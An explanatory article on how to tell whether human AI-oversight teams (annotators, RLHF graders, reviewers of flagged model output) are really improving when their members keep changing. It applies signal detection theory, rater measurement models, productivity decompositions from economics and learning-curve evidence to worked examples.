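# Measuring whether human oversight teams improve when their membership keeps changing

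## Oversight teams and what their scores measure

Companies that build large AI models depend on people to judge what the models do. Some of these people label the text or images a model learns from. Others choose the better of two chatbot answers, check conversations that an automatic filter has flagged, or try to provoke a model into misbehaving before the public can. An oversight team is a group of people who do this work for a developer or an outside evaluator.

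Oversight teams gain and lose members all the time, and managers follow their scores from one month or quarter to the next. When a score goes up, the members may have learned something, but the manager may also have hired better people, bought better software, sent the team easier cases or let the standard slip. Much of what is known about telling these causes apart comes from schools, airports and hospitals, which have long tested their own inspectors and examiners.

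### Who does the work

Annotators label data, for example by marking whether a post contains hate speech or whether one sentence follows from another. Model graders judge a model's output, usually by ranking two or more answers to the same request. Developers use the rankings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to favour the kinds of answers people preferred. Reviewers of flagged behaviour decide whether cases picked out by software or users are real problems, much as content moderators do for social media. Red teamers attack a model with prompts meant to draw out dangerous, biased or false output.

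"Reviewer" here means anyone on an oversight team who judges cases. Red teamers' success rates need separate treatment because what red teamers find depends heavily on how robust the target is.

Developers buy much of this labour from vendors. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, 160 US data workers named 28 vendors. About a fifth of the workers were independent contractors, 45% were part-time employees and 36% were full-time employees. One vendor, GlobalLogic, employed some of its workers directly and took on others through at least seven staffing firms. At the expensive end of the market, brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier supply AI companies with lawyers, coders and bankers for up to $150 an hour, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

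### Why membership changes

Tenure has to mean time on the team, since people can change teams several times while working for the same vendor. This can happen because projects stop without notice. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them", on a Chinese news portal) describes Katya, a former journalist who joined several hundred people writing sample questions and ideal answers through Mercor. The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation some days later. Mercor soon offered her a job on another team, grading chatbot conversations, and her induction session was 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

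Many reviewers also do the work on the side, and they come and go as their other commitments allow. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which the vendor Scale AI paid for, covers 914 US annotators on Scale's Outlier platform. More than half spent under 20 hours a week on annotation. Another 23% had a full-time job elsewhere, and 16% were freelancers looking for a full-time job.

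Vendors also remove people, sometimes because of their scores. Automated systems often flag workers who miss a metric and suspend them until they pass a retest, and 31% of AWU-CWA and TechEquity's respondents had been suspended. If low scorers leave, the average score of those who remain rises even if no one improves. But departures do not always depend on performance. One worker with a doctorate described layoffs in which people who had been promised a raise went first, regardless of how well they had done their jobs. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) also treats high turnover as a sign of the toll that violent and abusive material takes on labellers, though it gives no figure.

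Few turnover figures are available. The best comes from the union survey, whose respondents reported a median tenure of one year with their current employer; 21% had stayed longer than three years. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so the sample isn't random, and the survey counts time with a vendor. Median tenure also doesn't directly give a turnover rate, because it depends on changes in headcount. If a vendor's headcount had stayed constant, a median of one year would mean that half of last year's workforce had left, but if it had doubled over the year, the same median would be compatible with nobody leaving.

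Developers could answer this question from their own records, but they publish almost nothing about who is on these teams. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies. A few papers from 2022 and 2023 described workforces of 30 to 40 people, whom the developers had screened for reading comprehension, understanding of the guidelines, and agreement with the developers' own ratings of test cases. Chalkidis found no such information for recent models.

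*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, also omits how long workers stay. A company could satisfy its indicator on data labourers by disclosing only their pay, location and labour protections.

The average score on that index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and the fall is a small example of the problem. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and changed the list of companies between editions, and either change can move the average. Six companies that they scored in both years also dropped, by between 2 and 37 points, so the newly added companies cannot fully explain the fall, though the new indicators might.

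### Skilled people or a capable team

A manager who sees a team's score rise may want to know whether its members have become more skilled or whether the team has become more capable. These are different questions because hiring can make a team more capable without improving anyone's skills, as when a vendor replaces three weak graders with three strong ones. Entry tests also raise a team's average by changing who gets in. Eckman and colleagues sensibly recommend one, in which candidates must pass a set of cases with settled answers before they start work.

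A team's score can drop even while every member is improving, if novices replace veterans who leave.

A developer who only wants to know whether a team will handle next month's flagged conversations well can rely on a measure of the team's capability. A developer deciding whether to pay for a training course needs to know whether members improved or were replaced by better ones. Forecasters need to know this too, because gains from hiring continue only while better applicants keep applying, whereas a course that works can be repeated with new members.

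Between any two periods, a stayer is on the team in both, a joiner only in the later one, and a leaver only in the earlier one. The composition effect is the part of a change in the team's average score that comes from changes in who is on the team or how managers divide the work, rather than from changes in the members themselves.

### Accuracy and speed

The most direct measure of a reviewer is accuracy on known-answer cases, whose correct judgement was settled in advance. The industry calls them gold or golden items, and vendors mix them into the ordinary work. Companies use them because they cannot directly observe how carefully labellers think. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models this formally, with each annotator choosing a level of effort that the company never observes and has to estimate from the labels.

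Known answers can be wrong. *Minority Reports* (2025) cites errors on up to 10% of the samples in well-known benchmark datasets. Suppose the answer key for a yes-or-no task is wrong on 10% of cases, and that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the key's. A reviewer who is truly right 80% of the time will then score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and one who is right 84% of the time will score 77.2%, so a real difference of four points is measured as 3.2. Worse, a reviewer who learns to reproduce the key's mistakes will score higher.

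The known-answer cases may also differ from the rest of the job. A rater at the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company scored raters every week on quality-control tasks but trained them only for ordinary cases. He said he got tasks beyond that training several times a week. If the quality-control tasks are also ordinary cases, the weekly score measures only the easy part of his work.

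Speed, in cases per hour, is easy to record but hard to interpret. Workers typically get faster the longer they stay in the role, according to the Australian research centre ADM+S, and turnover costs companies money partly for that reason. But people also work faster under pressure. Of the union survey's respondents, 69% worked to an "average estimated time" per task, and more than half of those felt that the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One rater described getting five minutes' pay to check a video that could last three hours. A manager needs an accuracy figure from the same period to judge whether a faster team has learned or is skimming.

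### Agreement with others and with oneself

For many judgements nobody can supply a settled answer, and managers fall back on agreement between reviewers. Raw agreement flatters everyone, since two people who flag cases at random will still coincide fairly often. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two reviewers, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

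Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of reviewers and to graded scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated even when some ratings are missing, which is useful on a team where half the members have never judged the same case. On both measures, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Neither formula uses the correct answers, so agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two reviewers judge a set of cases, half of them bad. Each reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right (64% of cases) or both wrong (4%), for a total of 68%. Chance agreement is 50%, so κ = 0.18/0.50 = 0.36. If they then adopt a common rule that gives the wrong answer on 20% of cases, they agree every time. Kappa rises from 0.36 to 1, but each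 reviewer is still right 80% of the time.

Agreement can also rise because unreliable annotations are removed. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of how people judge the duration of events, collected five human annotations per task. It estimated each crowdworker's competence with a statistical model, filtered out unreliable annotations and recomputed alpha on the rest, repeating this for each batch until alpha reached 0.6. This is a reasonable way to clean a dataset, but as a measure of a team it would show reliability rising even though no one had learned anything. It would also favour annotators who sided with the majority, because the model estimates competence from the labels themselves.

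A different check is whether reviewers agree with themselves when the same case comes round again. Low self-agreement is bad news on almost any reading. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In about 20% of the pairs the person's two scores lay 15 or more points apart. (The prompts were similar, not identical, so some of that gap may be a real difference.)

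High self-agreement does not guarantee that a grader is measuring what the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a grader who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" will have very high self-agreement but will be measuring something else. Self-agreement also varies with what the reviewer has to reproduce. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert twice divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function. The expert reproduced the boundaries better than the labels. The study had only one reader and three texts, but it gives a reason not to report a single consistency figure for a task with several parts.

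### Discrimination and the decision threshold

Much oversight work involves deciding whether to flag a case or let it pass. A single accuracy figure for these decisions combines how well a reviewer tells bad cases from good ones with how readily the reviewer flags cases. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for this kind of task, measures the two separately.

The hit rate H is the share of bad cases that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of acceptable cases that the reviewer flags. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) explains these rates with a model in which each case produces some amount of evidence in the reviewer's mind. Bad cases produce more evidence on average, but the process is noisy, and the distributions for bad and acceptable cases overlap. The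 reviewer sets a threshold and flags every case whose evidence exceeds it.

That point is the decision threshold. The distance between the centres of the two distributions, in units of their standard deviation, is the reviewer's discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"). If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, the two rates are enough to calculate both quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

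Here z converts a percentage into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(80%) = 0.84. A reviewer whose threshold c is zero favours neither answer, and one with a negative c flags readily.

Suppose a team's hit rate rises from 80% to 90% while its false alarm rate rises from 20% to 35%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80% | 90% |
| False alarms | 20% | 35% |
| Discrimination d′ | 1.68 | 1.67 |
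| Threshold c | 0.00 | −0.45 |
| Accuracy if 10% of cases are bad | 80% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy if 50% of cases are bad | 80% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy if 80% of cases are bad | 80% | 85% |

Discrimination has stayed where it was. The reviewers catch more bad cases because they flag more of everything, and on this model only the threshold has moved. The bottom rows show how badly plain accuracy handles the change. A vendor who stocks the known-answer set mostly with bad cases would report a gain of five points. On live traffic in which one case in ten is bad, the same reviewers would have lost 12.5. (The break-even point is a set with 60% bad cases.)

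The developer may want a lower threshold if missing a bad case is much worse than taking an unnecessary second look. But lowering the threshold is a change of policy, and telling the team to flag more cases could have produced it in an afternoon.

The verdict does lean on the assumption of equal width, and here Sterchi and colleagues have an awkward result. They gave 31 certified airport screeners simulated X-ray images of bags, half of them containing a prohibited item, and told the screeners in one condition to decide as usual and in the other to flag more liberally. Under the liberal instruction d′ fell. The screeners had presumably not become worse at recognising knives because somebody told them to be more suspicious, and the eye-tracking data located the effect in their decisions and not in their search. An alternative measure, d_a, held constant. It allows the two curves to have different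 widths:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

where s is the spread of the harmless cases divided by the spread of the bad ones. In baggage screening s came out at around 0.5 to 0.6, perhaps because prohibited items vary so much in how hard they are to spot. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d_a with s = 0.5 alongside d′ when better data are lacking.

Applying that recommendation to the table above changes the answer, because d_a rises from 1.60 to 1.86. If reviewing AI output resembles screening bags, a team that became more willing to flag cases while its d′ stayed the same has got better at telling cases apart. A team can check whether the resemblance holds by asking reviewers to rate their confidence in each decision and calculating s from the ratings.

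### What goes into a score

Skill and threshold are two ingredients of an observed score, and there are more. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a measurement with several sources of error: the difficulty of the case, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and situational noise such as fatigue or distraction. These add up on a hidden scale, which a bell curve or a similar function then turns into a probability of getting the case right. Two additions make the model fit a changing team. Skill and severity need separate terms, and tools need a term of their own. In words:

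chance of a correct judgement = skill + tool help − case difficulty ± severity + noise

And in symbols, for reviewer i, case j and period t:

z(pᵢⱼₜ) = θᵢₜ + hᵢₜ − bⱼ + qⱼsᵢₜ + eᵢⱼₜ

The probability of a correct judgement is p, and z is the same conversion as before. Skill is θ, help from tools is h, the difficulty of the case is b and noise is e. Severity, s, is a reviewer's tendency to score the same work lower than others do. On a seven-point quality scale, it subtracts from every rating. With yes-or-no flags, a severe reviewer has a low threshold for flagging, and so is more often right on bad cases, where q is +1, and more often wrong on acceptable ones, where q is −1. In the worked example, skill, tools and difficulty together contribute 0.84 before and after, while severity rises from 0 to 0.45. Fuller models estimate each rater's severity from work that more than one rater has scored.

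Chew and colleagues estimated the size of these terms by fitting their model to 500 items on which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another. They counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. Items varied most (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the hidden scale), annotators less (0.30) and labelling rounds least (0.22). On such a task, a shift towards easier items could easily outweigh a change of annotators.

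They then redefined error as a judgement that the annotator no longer accepted when shown it again two months later. Under this definition, almost all the variation was between annotators (1.19) and almost none was between items (0.05). Four annotators are far too few to estimate how much people in general differ, but the reversal is striking because only the definition of error had changed.

The other terms change in everyday practice. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that until late 2024 Google encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, and then began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A change like that gives the same people harder cases, so their accuracy could fall even if none of them got worse at rating.

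Reviewers may use software tools openly, or secretly and against the rules. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes software at Uber that checks labels against the written rules while annotators work. The annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the errors it flagged. Comparing scores from before and after such a system is introduced means comparing unassisted people with assisted ones. According to *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026), several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools. Until somebody catches such reviewers, their scores are recorded as unassisted work.

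The equation also shows why a score alone cannot establish whether a team has improved. The value of p does not change if everyone's skill and every case's difficulty rise by the same amount, or if skill falls and tool help rises by the same amount. If a team gets new members, new cases and new software in the same quarter, any number of combinations of θ, b and h will reproduce its score exactly. More data of the same kind will not show which combination is correct. That requires some of the people, some of the cases, or the working conditions to stay the same from one period to the next.

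The same shift on the hidden scale can also produce different gains in accuracy, depending on where a reviewer starts. A shift of 0.15 takes a reviewer from 80% to 84%, but takes one who starts at 95% only to about 96.4%. A manager who compares gains in percentage points will conclude that weaker reviewers learn faster, even when everyone has moved by the same amount on the hidden scale.

### A ten-person team

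A hypothetical team of ten reviewers illustrates the difficulty. They check flagged conversations for an AI developer. Each quarter, every reviewer judges 100 cases with known answers, mixed unmarked into their ordinary work, so the team's accuracy is based on 1,000 judgements and each reviewer counts equally. In the first quarter, the team gets 800 right, or 80%. Between quarters, four new reviewers replace four of the original ten. In the second quarter, the team gets 840 right, or 84%.

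This team lost 40% of its original members in a quarter, which is fast turnover. A workforce of constant size that lost half its original members over a year, at a constant proportional rate, would lose about 16% of them in a quarter. The faster rate is plausible for a vendor that cancels and restarts projects at short notice.

Luck is unlikely to explain the whole rise, but it could. If all the judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 7.4 points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because only ten people made the judgements and some cases were hard for everybody.

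The manager would like to report that the reviewers are learning, which could explain the four-point rise in the team's average score. The average would also rise by four points if the four joiners each scored ten points higher than the person they replaced and the six stayers' scores did not change.

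## Separating the effects of joiners, leavers and stayers

To choose between these explanations, the manager has to look up the scores of the stayers, joiners and leavers separately. Suppose the records show that the six stayers averaged 82% in the first quarter and 83% in the second. The four leavers averaged 77% in the first quarter, and the four joiners averaged 85.5% in the second. These figures fit the team's totals, since 0.6 × 82 + 0.4 × 77 = 80 and 0.6 × 83 + 0.4 × 85.5 = 84. The stayers improved by one percentage point, much less than the team's four.

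Economists have the same problem with industries. Output per worker in an industry can rise because its firms become more productive, because productive firms open, or because unproductive firms close. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, worked out how to divide the rise among these causes. Economists still use their method. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025), for example, applies it to Indonesian firms. The method works just as well with reviewers in place of firms.

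### The formula

Let S, J and L be the average scores of the stayers, joiners and leavers, with 1 marking the earlier period and 2 the later one. Let w be a group's share of the team's work. In the earlier period the team consists of stayers and leavers, so its average is the stayers' average plus an adjustment for the leavers:

team₁ = S₁ + w_L × (L₁ − S₁)

In the later period it consists of stayers and joiners:

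team₂ = S₂ + w_J × (J₂ − S₂)

Subtracting one from the other gives Melitz and Polanec's formula:

change = (S₂ − S₁) + w_J × (J₂ − S₂) + w_L × (S₁ − L₁)

For the ten-person team, the stayers contribute 83 − 82 = 1 point, the joiners contribute 0.4 × (85.5 − 83) = 1 point, and the leavers contribute 0.4 × (82 − 77) = 2 points. So three of the four points are a composition effect, mostly from departures. Without any new hires, the six stayers would have averaged 83% in the second quarter, three points above the original team.

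The stayers' one-point gain is the change the manager would have seen if those six people had been the whole team in both quarters. Without the joiners, the second quarter's average would have been 83% instead of 84%, and without the leavers, the first quarter's would have been 82% instead of 80%. These figures assume that nobody's score depends on who else is on the team.

Economists usually take the logarithm of productivity before applying the formula, but this is unnecessary for accuracy scores. Melitz and Polanec show in an appendix that the division into survivors, entrants and exiters works the same way on raw values. Bruhn, Grebel and Nesta found in *The fallacy in productivity decomposition* that taking logarithms substantially distorted the results for French manufacturing firms between 2009 and 2018.

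### Choosing the comparison group

Other formulas divide the same four points differently. Because the shares of work add up to 1 in each period, subtracting the same number from every score doesn't alter the total change. This lets the two main older formulas measure all three groups against a single benchmark. Zvi Griliches and Haim Regev's *Productivity and Firm Turnover in Israeli Industry* (1992) uses the average of the two periods' averages, which is 82% for the ten-person team. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001) uses the earlier period's average, here 80%. Melitz and Polanec instead compare joiners and leavers with the stayers of the same period.

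| Formula | Joiners compared with | Leavers compared with | Stayers | Joiners | Leavers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melitz and Polanec | 83 | 82 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Griliches and Regev | 82 | 82 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Foster and colleagues | 80 | 80 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

A manager using Foster and colleagues' formula would conclude that recruitment had helped the most, but with either of the other two formulas, the manager would conclude that departures had.

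The case for Melitz and Polanec's formula is clearest when all the reviewers are equally good. Suppose new software raises everyone from 80% to 84%, and the four joiners also score 84%. Replacing four people with four equally good ones makes no difference, and Melitz and Polanec's formula attributes all four points to the stayers. Foster and colleagues' formula attributes 1.6 points to the joiners, because it compares people who have the software with a team that didn't have it yet. Griliches and Regev's formula attributes 0.8 points to the joiners and 0.8 to the leavers.

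Melitz and Polanec measured this problem in data on Slovenian manufacturing, where productivity grew fast after the economic reforms of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Output per worker rose by 50.3 log points between 1995 and 2000 (a log point is close to a percentage point when changes are small). New firms were less productive than surviving firms in every year, so they lowered the average, and Melitz and Polanec's formula gives them a contribution of −2.3 points. Griliches and Regev's formula gives +4.1, and Foster and colleagues' gives +9.9. Both older formulas also understate the survivors' contribution, giving around 34.5 points instead of 44.9.

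In the year from 1995 to 1996, the three estimates for new firms were within 0.7 points of each other. The estimates diverge as the survivors improve, because the fixed benchmark falls further behind them. A manager comparing consecutive quarters in which little changed can therefore use any of the three, but the choice matters when comparing results across several years or a major software release.

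Melitz and Polanec's term "bias" is fair if the question is whether turnover helped, but the older formulas do show how much the stayers' improvement directly added to the team's output. The stayers handled only 60% of the second quarter's work, so their one-point gain directly raised the team's output by 0.6 points. That figure does not measure how much the typical stayer improved.

### When some reviewers do more of the work

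So far we have assumed that every reviewer has the same workload, which is unusual when many people annotate part-time. The formula handles unequal workloads by using shares of the work instead of shares of the headcount, and the two can differ a lot. For example, new firms in Slovenia made up 42% of all firms by 2000 but employed only 23% of the workers.

A manager can also raise a team's accuracy by giving more cases to its better reviewers. The economists Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes devised a way to measure this in 1996, which Melitz and Polanec build into their own formula. For reviewer i with accuracy aᵢ and share of the work wᵢ:

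weighted average = simple average + Σ (wᵢ − w̄) × (aᵢ − ā)

Here w̄ and ā are the averages of the shares and the scores. The sum is called the covariance term, and it is positive when the more accurate reviewers handle more of the cases. There is no need to calculate it person by person because, as Kuosmanen and Kuosmanen (2023) point out in *Inter-industry and intra-industry switching as sources of productivity growth*, it equals the weighted average of the scores minus their simple average.

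Suppose that in the second quarter three of the six stayers score 88% and the other three score 78%. Their simple average is 83%, as before. If the manager gives the stronger three 60% of the cases that stayers handle, the stayers' weighted average becomes 0.6 × 88 + 0.4 × 78 = 84%, so the covariance term is 1 point. If the stayers had equal workloads in the first quarter, their contribution to the team's rise is now 2 points, one from higher scores and one from the new division of work.

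The whole team's weighted average rises to 84.6%, a gain of 4.6 points. The joiners judge exactly as before, but their contribution falls from 1 point to 0.4 × (85.5 − 84) = 0.6 points, because the stayers' output has improved and adding the joiners to it helps less.

In Slovenia, the shift of workers towards more productive surviving firms accounted for about 12 of the 50 points, roughly three times what the older formulas show. I know of no comparable figure for an oversight team, but any manager with individual scores and workloads could calculate one.

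Both averages are worth reporting because the simple average tracks how accurate the reviewers are, while the weighted average is a better guide to the quality of the team's output. A vendor can easily confuse the two. If software inserts a known-answer case after every 20 ordinary ones, busier reviewers answer more known-answer cases, so pooling all the answers produces an average weighted by workload. That average can rise when the best reviewers work longer hours, even if everyone's accuracy is unchanged.

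Errors in workload records also distort the results, especially when the score is cases per hour. A reviewer who forgets to stop the timer appears to work longer and more slowly. If the timer is right the next quarter, the reviewer seems to speed up, and a formula that weights people by their earlier hours gives this false improvement extra weight. Foster and colleagues describe the same problem in factories. They generally recommend their own formula but acknowledge that Griliches and Regev's is less sensitive to such errors, because it averages the two periods' shares and so dilutes the errors.

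### How far apart the periods are

The length of the comparison determines who counts as a stayer. Foster and colleagues report that in US manufacturing, plants that had opened since the starting year accounted for 1% of employment in a one-year comparison and 26% in a ten-year one. Oversight teams can change much faster. If the ten-person team replaced a random 40% of its members every quarter, only about 13% of the original members would remain after a year, so the stayers' contribution for the year would be measured from just one or two people.

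A longer comparison also counts some learning as part of the joiners' contribution. If someone joins in the second quarter at 78% and reaches 86% by the fifth, a comparison of the first and fifth quarters treats them as a joiner who scores 86%, so their improvement looks like good recruitment. Comparing each quarter with the next would more accurately record a weak joiner and then a stayer who improved.

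People who move between teams need their own category. Kuosmanen and Kuosmanen faced a similar problem when studying Finland's technology industry during and after Nokia's decline. Many hardware firms switched to services, and standard methods count such a firm as closing in one industry and opening in another. The researchers measured these firms separately. A vendor could do the same for reviewers like Katya, whom Mercor moved to another team when her project ended. She was a joiner there, but her score would be weak evidence of how well the vendor recruits new people.

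### What lies behind the three contributions

The contributions are less certain than the total. If all the judgements were independent, the standard errors would be about 2.2 points for the stayers' gain of 1 point, 0.9 for the joiners' 1 point and 1.05 for the leavers' 2 points. None of the three contributions is clearly different from zero at the usual 95% level, although the four-point total is. *Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition*, by Hyytinen, Ilmakunnas and Maliranta, gives a method for calculating standard errors for the simple average and the covariance term, so a manager can report the uncertainty in both.

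The stayers' scores can rise because the cases got easier, so even a precise estimate of their gain would not show that they had learned anything. If the second quarter's cases were two points easier for everyone, a one-point gain would mean the stayers had got one point worse on cases of constant difficulty. The joiners' contribution is safer from this problem because it compares people who worked in the same quarter, so a change that raises everyone's score equally cancels out.

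The joiners' contribution describes only the people who joined that quarter, and the next cohort may differ. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen, 2024) provides a small example. The researchers recruited people through the online platform Prolific to judge whether interviewers were paraphrasing their guests. Candidates took a training session, planned to last 15 minutes, with two comprehension checks and two attention checks. About half of those who finished it passed. For one set of 100 interview excerpts, the researchers ran the training on six different days in June 2023. People who joined later took longer and passed fewer checks, even though the platform and the task were the same.

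Wegmann and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they recruited everyone at once for their later studies. Perhaps the most experienced people on the platform pick up new tasks first, but nobody tested this. The researchers expected little effect on the quality of the published labels because they excluded anyone who failed the checks. A vendor with a similar entry test might also see its pass rate fall before its reviewers' accuracy did, but without a test, the weaker candidates would start reviewing immediately.

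The leavers' contribution is the easiest to misread, because departures may depend on performance. Griliches and Regev found that Israeli firms that later closed were already less productive several years earlier, which they called the "shadow of death". Reviewers may also do worse before they leave, for instance because they have heard the project is ending and are looking for other work. In that case, their 77% reflects a bad final quarter and understates their skill.

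This also affects the stayers' figure. If people who are getting worse tend to leave, the stayers will show a better trend than the original ten would have. The leavers have no second-quarter scores, so a study cannot check this directly, but it can set bounds on what those scores might have been.

### Low scores that rise by chance

Luck complicates matters further when a manager uses scores to decide who leaves. A reviewer whose true accuracy is 80% will score outside the range of 76% to 84% on about one in four 100-case tests. The lowest scorers in any quarter are likely to have been unlucky, so their scores tend to rise the next quarter, an effect called regression to the mean. Foster and colleagues cite strong evidence of the same effect in studies of productivity growth in factories.

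In a hypothetical team, all ten reviewers have a true accuracy of 80%. After the first quarter, the manager replaces the four lowest scorers with four equally accurate people. On average, the four leavers will have scored about 76.4% and the six stayers about 82.4%, purely by luck. In the second quarter, everyone averages 80%. Melitz and Polanec's formula then gives +2.4 points for the departures and −2.4 for the stayers. These figures wrongly suggest that the manager removed weak reviewers and that the stayers became less accurate.

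Luck could also explain the gap in the earlier hypothetical team. Its leavers averaged 77% and its stayers 82%, a gap of five points, and luck alone would produce a gap of six if the manager had dismissed the lowest scorers. Suppose that is how the four people left, and that all ten were really 80% accurate. The stayers then improved from 80% to 83%, so the correct split would be three points from stayers, one from joiners and none from leavers, instead of one, one and two.

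If the four left because their other jobs became busier, there is no reason to think the stayers had been luckier, and 1 + 1 + 2 remains the best estimate. The manager therefore needs to know why people left as well as how they scored.

Regression to the mean can also make a useless training course look effective. If the manager of the ten identical reviewers had kept the four lowest scorers and sent them on a course, their average score would have risen by about 3.6 points even if the course taught them nothing.

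A simple precaution is to choose people using one set of cases and measure them using another. The manager could use 50 of each reviewer's 100 known-answer cases to decide who needs training, and the other 50 as the starting point for measuring improvement. Luck on the first 50 would not carry over to the rest. The two sets should come from different weeks, since a reviewer who is ill or distracted one week may do badly on every case from that week. Splitting the cases makes each score less precise. For a reviewer who is 80% accurate, halving the number of cases raises the standard error of the score from 4 percentage points to 5.7.

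## How much individual reviewers learn with experience

The six reviewers who stayed on the ten-person team scored one point higher in the second quarter than in the first. Even if luck and easier cases explain none of that gain, the manager would still want to know whether another quarter will bring another point. That depends on how fast people learn this kind of work and when they stop improving.

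### The shape of a learning curve

Practice usually helps most at the start. Psychologists describe the slowdown with either a power law or an exponential curve. If e(n) is the share of cases that a reviewer gets wrong in month n, the formulas are:

power law: e(n) = e(1) × n^(−k)

exponential: e(n) = f + [e(1) − f] × r^(n−1)

Under the power law, each doubling of practice cuts errors by the same percentage, so improvement slows but never stops. Under the exponential, the error rate falls toward a floor, f, and the reviewer closes the same fraction of the remaining gap every month.

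Forecasts depend on which curve is used. The table compares two forecasts for a reviewer who gets 30% of cases wrong in the first month. Under the power law, the error rate falls by a fifth with every doubling of experience (k = 0.32). Under the exponential curve, it falls toward a floor of 17.4%, closing just under half of the remaining gap each month (r = 0.525).

| Month | Errors, power law | Errors, exponential |
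|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 21.1% | 20.9% |
| 4 | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| 8 | 15.4% | 17.5% |
| 16 | 12.3% | 17.4% |

Four months of scores are not enough to tell these curves apart. Even in month 8, they differ by only two points, which is less than the standard error of a 100-case test. The gap reaches five points in month 16, but many reviewers will have left by then.

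Averaging across reviewers makes the shape of individual learning curves harder to recognise. If every reviewer follows an exponential curve but some learn faster than others, the team's average levels off more gradually than any exponential and can look like a power law. A manager who extrapolates from the average may therefore expect gains that no individual will make.

### Averages over the people who stay

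A more serious mistake is to plot average scores against tenure and call the result a learning curve. The people with long tenure are the ones who didn't leave. Suppose five reviewers start together, none of them ever improves, and the weakest leaves each month:

| Reviewer | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | left | |
| B | 75% | 75% | left |
| C | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| D | 85% | 85% | 85% |
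| E | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Average of those present | 80% | 82.5% | 85% |

The average rises by five points in two months, although each person's own change is zero.

Shaw and Lazear (2007), in *Tenure and Output*, studied payroll data from Safelite, a US company that replaces car windshields. Under hourly pay, an individual installer's wage did not rise over the first 19 months. Average pay still rose steeply with tenure because the lowest-paid installers were much more likely to quit or lose their jobs.

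Departures can also hide learning. In *Productivity Returns to Experience in the Teacher Labor Market*, Papay and Kraft (2014) point out that if the best teachers kept leaving, average performance could be the same at every level of experience even though every teacher improved with experience.

The remedy is to calculate each person's change first, then average the changes. In a regression, this means giving each person their own starting level, which economists call a fixed effect. Like the stayers' contribution, the result excludes anyone who left before a second measurement.

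### Evidence from other workplaces

Safelite also recorded how many windshields each installer fitted every month, so Shaw and Lazear could measure output directly. They tracked 1,225 people who joined in 1994 and 1995 and found that individuals' output was 53% higher after a year than at the start. The gain was 62% for installers on hourly pay and 37% for those paid per windshield.

When Shaw and Lazear pooled all installers instead of following individuals, the early part of the learning curve was more than 50% steeper. Installers who left within six months started with lower output and learned more slowly. Under hourly pay, their first-month output was 37% below that of installers who stayed, although their starting pay was only 6% lower.

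The number of windshields installed per day depends on effort as well as skill. Safelite moved from hourly pay to pay per windshield during the study, and installers who switched became 18% more productive. Presumably they already knew how to work faster. Some of the first-year gain under hourly pay may also have come from effort, with new installers working harder as they saw that people who kept their jobs earned more.

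Over a longer period, output peaked in the second year and then fell, from 2.9 windshields a day to 2 when workers were paid per windshield. Shaw and Lazear think boredom is a more likely reason than lost skill. A team's veterans may therefore score below their ability, and a manager who assumes that experience always helps will miss this.

Weiss (1994), in *Productivity Changes without Formal Training*, found a shorter learning period among about 2,000 new production workers at three plants of a telecommunications manufacturer. Between the first and second months, the median worker's output rose by between 11% and 45%, depending on the plant and the year of hiring. Between the fifth and sixth months, it rose by 1% at most. (Part of the initial jump is an artefact, because new workers spent some of their first month watching others.)

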